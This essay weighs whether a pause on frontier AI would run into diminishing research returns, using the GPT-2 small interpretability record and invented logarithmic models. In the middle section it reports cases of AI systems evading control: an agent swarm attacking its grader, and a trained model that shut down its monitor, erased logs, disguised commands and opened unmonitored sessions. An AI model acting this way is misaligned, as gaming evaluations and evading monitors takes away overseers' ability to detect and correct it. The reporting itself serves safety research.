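A better test is where the ideas about GPT-2 small came from. Researchers discovered induction heads by training toy models simpler than GPT-2 small. The dose account of self-repair came from studying models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which were far behind the frontier by October 2026. A pause that stopped only frontier training would not have prevented either discovery. But Nanda's example of a model that recognizes when it is being tested could only come from a stronger model. The opponent was probably right that researchers can't study some problems before they exist, but the record doesn't support the broader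 claim that researchers stop gaining insight without stronger models.

One of the two main replies from defenders of a pause is that researchers are far from exhausting what they can learn from current models. In a 2026 discussion, one participant mentioned the comparison between aligning future AI now and trying to make jetliners safe while people still fly turboprops, and another answered that the turboprops weren't safe yet either. On this view, AI developers have tricks that usually work but no theory of why they work. Work on GPT-2 small supports this reply, since most of the model remains unexplained after seven years. But it also gives a reason for caution, because learning from an unexplained model can still take a great deal of work.

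The other reply is that a pause can be lifted. If researchers turn out to need more advanced AI, governments can let capabilities rise again slowly. People would then lose only the time it took to discover the mistake, plus whatever benefits they missed meanwhile.

For this to work, someone has to recognize that research has stalled, which is difficult. In 2025, a reviewer of the work on self-repair might have concluded that more effort would only add exceptions, but the simpler dose account appeared the next year.

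Governments would also have to lift the pause gradually. The opponent from 2023 expected a political fight over this that would have little to do with the state of the research. The opponent also worried about hardware. If a pause doesn't cover chip development, and the computing power one can buy per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, it will be $2^{10/2.5} = 16$ times greater after ten years. Developers could then train much stronger models as soon as the pause ended. This problem grows with the length of the pause while the yield from research falls, so a pause could eventually become too long even for people who supported it at first.

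### Returns over a pause, with invented numbers

Suppose that the insight researchers get from a frozen model after $E$ units of effort is

$$I(E) = \ln(1 + E)$$

Nobody has measured such a curve for any model. I chose this one as a convenient example in which each unit of effort adds less than the one before. The first ten units give $\ln 11 = 2.40$, and the next ten add $\ln 21 - \ln 11 = 0.65$, about 27% as much.

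Now suppose that after ten units somebody invents a new method that reveals things the old one couldn't. If everyone switches to it and it follows the same curve from the beginning, the next ten units give another 2.40. The timing matters less than one might expect. If the method arrives after 15 units, the second half of the pause still gives 2.17. Even if it arrives with one unit left, that unit adds 0.69, more than the old method gives in the whole second half.

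A new method is not guaranteed. If there is a 30% chance that one appears at the halfway point, the expected value of the second half of the pause is 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 2.40 = 1.17. That is nearly twice the 0.65 expected without a new method, but only half of what the first ten units gave. New methods can also disappoint, as sparse autoencoders did in some ways. If only half of what a new method finds is new, the second half gives 1.20 instead of 2.40.

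A pause is mostly meant to make later models safer, so insight is valuable mainly to the extent that it carries over to them. If 50% carries over throughout, the two halves are worth 1.20 and 0.32, and their ratio is unchanged. But on GPT-2 small, broad outlines carried over to other models better than details did, and the outlines mostly came first. If 60% of the early insight and 30% of the late insight carries over, the two halves are worth 1.44 and 0.19.

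| Assumption | First ten units | Next ten units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One method | 2.40 | 0.65 |
| New method after 10 units | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| New method after 15 units | 2.40 | 2.17 |
| One method, 50% carries over | 1.20 | 0.32 |
| One method, 60% of early and 30% of late insight carries over | 1.44 | 0.19 |

The second half is therefore worth anything from 13% to 100% of the first, depending on assumptions that the GPT-2 small record can't settle.

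The same curve gives a different impression if the pause lasts until researchers reach a goal. Reaching insight $I$ takes $e^I - 1$ units of effort, so an insight of 2.40 takes 10 units and an insight of 4.80 takes 120. If researchers find a new method after the first 10 units, reaching 4.80 takes only 20 in total. Two people who agree completely about how fast returns diminish can therefore want different pauses. Someone who thinks 2.40 is enough should want a short pause, while someone who thinks 4.80 is necessary should want either a very long one or much more work on finding new methods.

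### Where GPT-2 small is a poor guide

Frontier models can do many things that GPT-2 small can't, so there should be more to discover in them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that the models of 2023 could not act as coherent agents and were not capable of significant deception, manipulation or cheating. He compares slowing down to study their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

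One of Amodei's examples is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack into the grader that evaluated its performance. GPT-2 small sometimes predicts the wrong name when completing a sentence, but it shows no comparable behavior for researchers to investigate.

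*Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) describes a more controlled example from Anthropic's own research. Researchers trained a model on 80 tasks that they knew it could cheat on. They then gave it a hard mathematical proof and had a monitor watch for a particular cheat. When the model couldn't find an honest solution, it tried to shut down the monitor and erase the log. It also disguised its commands and tried to start a second session that it expected nobody to monitor. It tried to get around the safeguards in 38% of sessions under one prompt and 86% under a more aggressive one. Before this training, it had done so in 0% and 2%.

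A behavior like this involves many steps and several ways of evading control. Researchers can ask which parts of the model represent the monitor, the goal and the plan, and they can compare the versions before and after the training. However, researchers created the behavior by training a frontier model further. If "frozen" means only that the strongest permitted model stays the same, they could still do this with their own copies, but a rule against changing any weights would forbid the experiment and remove a useful method.

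Having more to find would delay diminishing returns. To include this in the example, let $K$ stand for how much there is to find, and write

$$I(E) = K \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{E}{K}\right)$$

With $K = 1$, this is the earlier curve. With $K = 10$, the first ten units give 6.93 and the next ten give 4.05, which is 58% as much, compared with 27% when $K = 1$.

But frontier models are also much larger, so each experiment and explanation takes more work. He and colleagues could test all 10,296 pairs of GPT-2 small's heads. A hypothetical model with 10,000 heads would have about 50 million pairs, and every test would require running a far larger network. If a unit of effort accomplishes only a tenth as much, the first ten units in the example with $K = 10$ give 0.95 and the next ten give 0.87. Returns then hardly diminish, but they are low from the start. The more realistic worry about frontier models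 may be that progress during a pause would stay steady for years but be too slow.

Frontier models are also harder to access. Anyone can download GPT-2 small, and many separate groups found errors in each other's work on it. Researchers outside the leading companies generally can't do the same with the companies' strongest models, because they don't have the weights. Amodei proposes that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, and has committed Anthropic to doing so. Ball reports that these evaluators will get desks, badges and laptops, and can publish findings without giving Anthropic editorial control. This would help check a company's claims, but a few embedded evaluators can't replace the many people who could try their own ideas on a public model. Ball also complains that most of the knowledge gained from slowing down would stay inside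 the companies.

Frontier models may be easier for their developers to study than GPT-2 small in one respect. A company that kept its training data and checkpoints could use them during a pause to see how circuits formed, which nobody outside OpenAI can do for GPT-2 small.

### New small models and AI researchers

Most proposals for a pause are about stronger AI, so they wouldn't necessarily stop researchers from training new weak models. Even with the frontier model fixed, interpretability researchers could keep producing new models to study by retraining small ones from new seeds or making them sparse.

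One way to define such a pause would be to limit how well a model can predict text. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using this as a shared measure of progress. It is measured by loss, or equivalently perplexity, and lower values mean better prediction. A rule based only on this would let researchers train any number of models whose loss stays above the limit. The rule would need to account for companies splitting words into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its models' perplexity per token and makes them look closer to any fixed limit.

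*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, mentions another gap. Loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches it to write code and solve science problems, among other things. Companies could therefore keep improving their models in that stage under a limit on loss alone. Existing models also become more useful when people can afford to let them try many ideas and check their own work. Because models' behavior can change while loss stays fixed, researchers might have new things to study, and new risks to worry about, even during such a pause.

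The largest difference from the research on GPT-2 small may be who does the work. People did nearly all of it, but one researcher expects AI systems to do most of the safety research in a future pause, and argues that the pause's management will therefore matter more than its length. This researcher would prefer one year with a trusted safety expert in charge to three years with the average head of an AI company, at least if a government orders the pause and it starts late. Good management could make research more than ten times as fast, while making a pause ten times as long would require immense political will.

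In the example with the logarithmic curve, these two changes have the same effect, because effort is speed multiplied by time. Ten units of effort give 2.40, and a hundred give 4.62, whether the work takes ten times as long or goes ten times as fast. Faster research also reaches the flatter part of the curve sooner. After a year of work, very fast AI systems might have little left to find unless they are also good at inventing new methods.

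The researcher illustrates the choice of AI system with invented speeds and risks, where "risk" means the chance per year of an existential catastrophe. The last two columns show what they would imply for a project that would take people 40 years:

| AI system | Speed compared with people | Risk per year | Time needed | Total risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weakest | 10 times | 0.2% | 4 years | 0.8% |
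| Middle | 20 times | 1% | 2 years | 2% |
| Strongest | 40 times | 5% | 1 year | 5% |

On these numbers, the slowest system is the safest because risk rises faster than speed, but using it requires a four-year pause. A longer pause lets the people in charge rely on weaker AI systems that they have more reason to trust, so the length of a pause is harder to separate from its management than the researcher suggests.

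Automated research may not help this much. A participant in the same discussion guessed that AI will become dangerous before it speeds up the relevant research even twofold. In that case, a pause would have to begin early and people would do most of the work, as they did on GPT-2 small. The researcher disagreed, because AI systems' research skills had been growing faster than their misalignment or their ability to sabotage.

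For interpretability, people would also have to check the AI systems' findings. Haklay and colleagues found with their agent that this is hard when there is no published answer to compare with. The researcher who expects AI to do most of the work also thinks the speed of that work will depend mainly on which systems people can trust and whether people can understand the findings. If an AI produces a thousand explanations a day and people can check only ten, reliable progress depends largely on how fast people can check them.

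Another participant expected everyone to die as soon as any pause of fixed length ended. On that view, a three-year pause is worth three times as much as a one-year pause because people live for three more years instead of one. Diminishing returns to research don't affect this argument.

### What a year or two would buy

By autumn 2026, people disagreed less about whether extra time would help than about how much was needed. In his earlier essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei had compared AI progress to a bus that people can steer but not stop. In September 2026 he called for slowing down, and estimated that even one or two extra years before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers use the time to advance alignment.

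Ball reports that Amodei lists four areas that would benefit from the time: operations (such as monitoring and keeping training environments clean), alignment, interpretability, and testing. Amodei compares interpretability to an fMRI scan, which records brain activity. Testing is on the list because more capable models get better at appearing aligned while hiding problems. Looking inside a model might then reveal problems that don't show in its behavior.

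Amodei doesn't say how much understanding a year would bring. "Almost endless" is a judgment about how much there is to learn, not how fast people can learn it. But diminishing returns should not be a serious objection over a period as short as a year or two. On GPT-2 small, the two years after the IOI paper were among the most productive. If research on frontier models follows a similar course, Amodei's proposal covers the period when it is most productive.

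The AI Futures Project, which models the pace of AI development, wants much more time. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a reply to an essay Amodei published in November, that reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years of slowdown. The group doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up safety research. Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary because the US lead over China is much shorter than the time required.

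Diminishing returns affect this proposal more. Suppose that researchers do five units of work a year and that the first logarithmic curve applies. The curve reaches 2.40 after two years and $\ln 51 = 3.93$ after ten, so the last eight years add 1.53, less than two thirds of what the first two gave. But if safety requires 3.5, researchers need 32 units of work, which takes a little over six years. Two years are then not enough, however productive they were. Lifland's position is about this requirement. Evidence that later research yields less is therefore a poor argument against his position, unless the later years yield so little that researchers would never meet the requirement.

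Lifland's summary of the disagreements with Amodei doesn't mention interpretability. It focuses on how long various measures would delay dangerous AI, without estimating what researchers would learn in that time. Amodei's November essay mentions interpretability only briefly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it.

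The case for extra time need not depend on interpretability. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, starts from the premise that learning to build each new level of AI safely takes time, and that developers fail if they don't have enough time before they build the next level. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He thinks AI systems can help a lot because human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, but it still matters how much time those systems have. The essay's introduction makes this case without mentioning interpretability, and the argument applies to any safety work that takes time.

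Carlsmith especially favors having the option to slow down if the evidence gets worse, which the essay calls "building the brakes". Nobody knows how much the fifth year of studying a frozen frontier model would add, so it makes sense to create the ability to pause for five years without committing now to use all five.

### Stopping and slowing down

The research on GPT-2 small is directly relevant only to a pause, during which the strongest model stays fixed. Slower development would still replace that model, but less often. Researchers would get a new model before they had learned everything they could from the old one, though they would have more time with each model than they do now.

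Amodei favors slowing down. The September essay says pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress, and the November essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland would instead pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and convince China that the US is serious. The US would then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, the US would resume as slowly as it could without falling behind.

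The logarithmic example shows what researchers lose by staying with one model. Suppose they spend ten units of effort on it and half of their insight carries over to its successor. If they stay for another ten units, their insight into the successor is 0.5 × 3.04 = 1.52. If they switch instead, they start with 1.20, equivalent to 2.32 units of direct work on the successor, and ten more units bring them to $\ln 13.32 = 2.59$.

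Researchers therefore learn more about the new model by switching, as the opponent of pausing claimed in 2023. But the new model has to exist first, and their knowledge of this more dangerous system starts at only 1.20. People who favor a pause would say that an accident is most likely at this point. The example measures only what researchers learn, but the decision also depends on what could go wrong while they learn it.

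Slowdowns can differ widely in how much they delay AI progress, depending on their details. Amodei's November essay proposes not using a significantly stronger model to improve future models for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all office work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. By contrast, the group estimates that delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continues would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it thinks this is a slight underestimate.

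These delays are short compared with the time it took to correct the early findings about GPT-2 small. Researchers took two years to discover that the position signal in IOI depends on the word "and", and nearly four to explain many of the model's mistakes on that task. AI systems could make such work much faster, but if they don't, 60 to 90 days would be enough to look for known warning signs in a new model but not to understand it.

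Other proposals would change the pace much more. One suggestion from the 2026 discussion is to slow AI so that the amount of progress made during 2025 would take 5 to 10 years. Its supporters like that nobody would have to decide when to start and end a pause. Another participant wanted development to halt completely after each step until there is broad agreement that scientists understand the strongest existing models.

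Pachocki's proposal resembles the second idea. In the passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki suggests that developers agree on limits and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. The passage's example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of a model's written reasoning, so developers might be able to reach it without any advance in interpretability.

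If a pause lasts until researchers reach a milestone, diminishing returns could make it much longer, because each further bit of understanding takes more work than the last. Under a fixed end date, they would instead leave people knowing less when development resumes. Companies would also have a strong incentive to choose a milestone that is easy to reach, or a test that is easy to pass. Since the IOI circuit's score depended heavily on the test, a milestone such as "we understand this behavior" would have to specify the test in advance.

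Carlsmith writes that halting all progress ("red-lighting") is simpler than also allowing safety research during the halt and approving further steps once they are safe enough ("green-lighting"). International institutions might struggle to evaluate models and approve new ones unless countries share algorithms and other secrets. But a pause that only halts progress doesn't ensure that researchers can study the frozen models. Getting the weights, computing power and permission to train smaller models could affect what they learn more than an extra year would.
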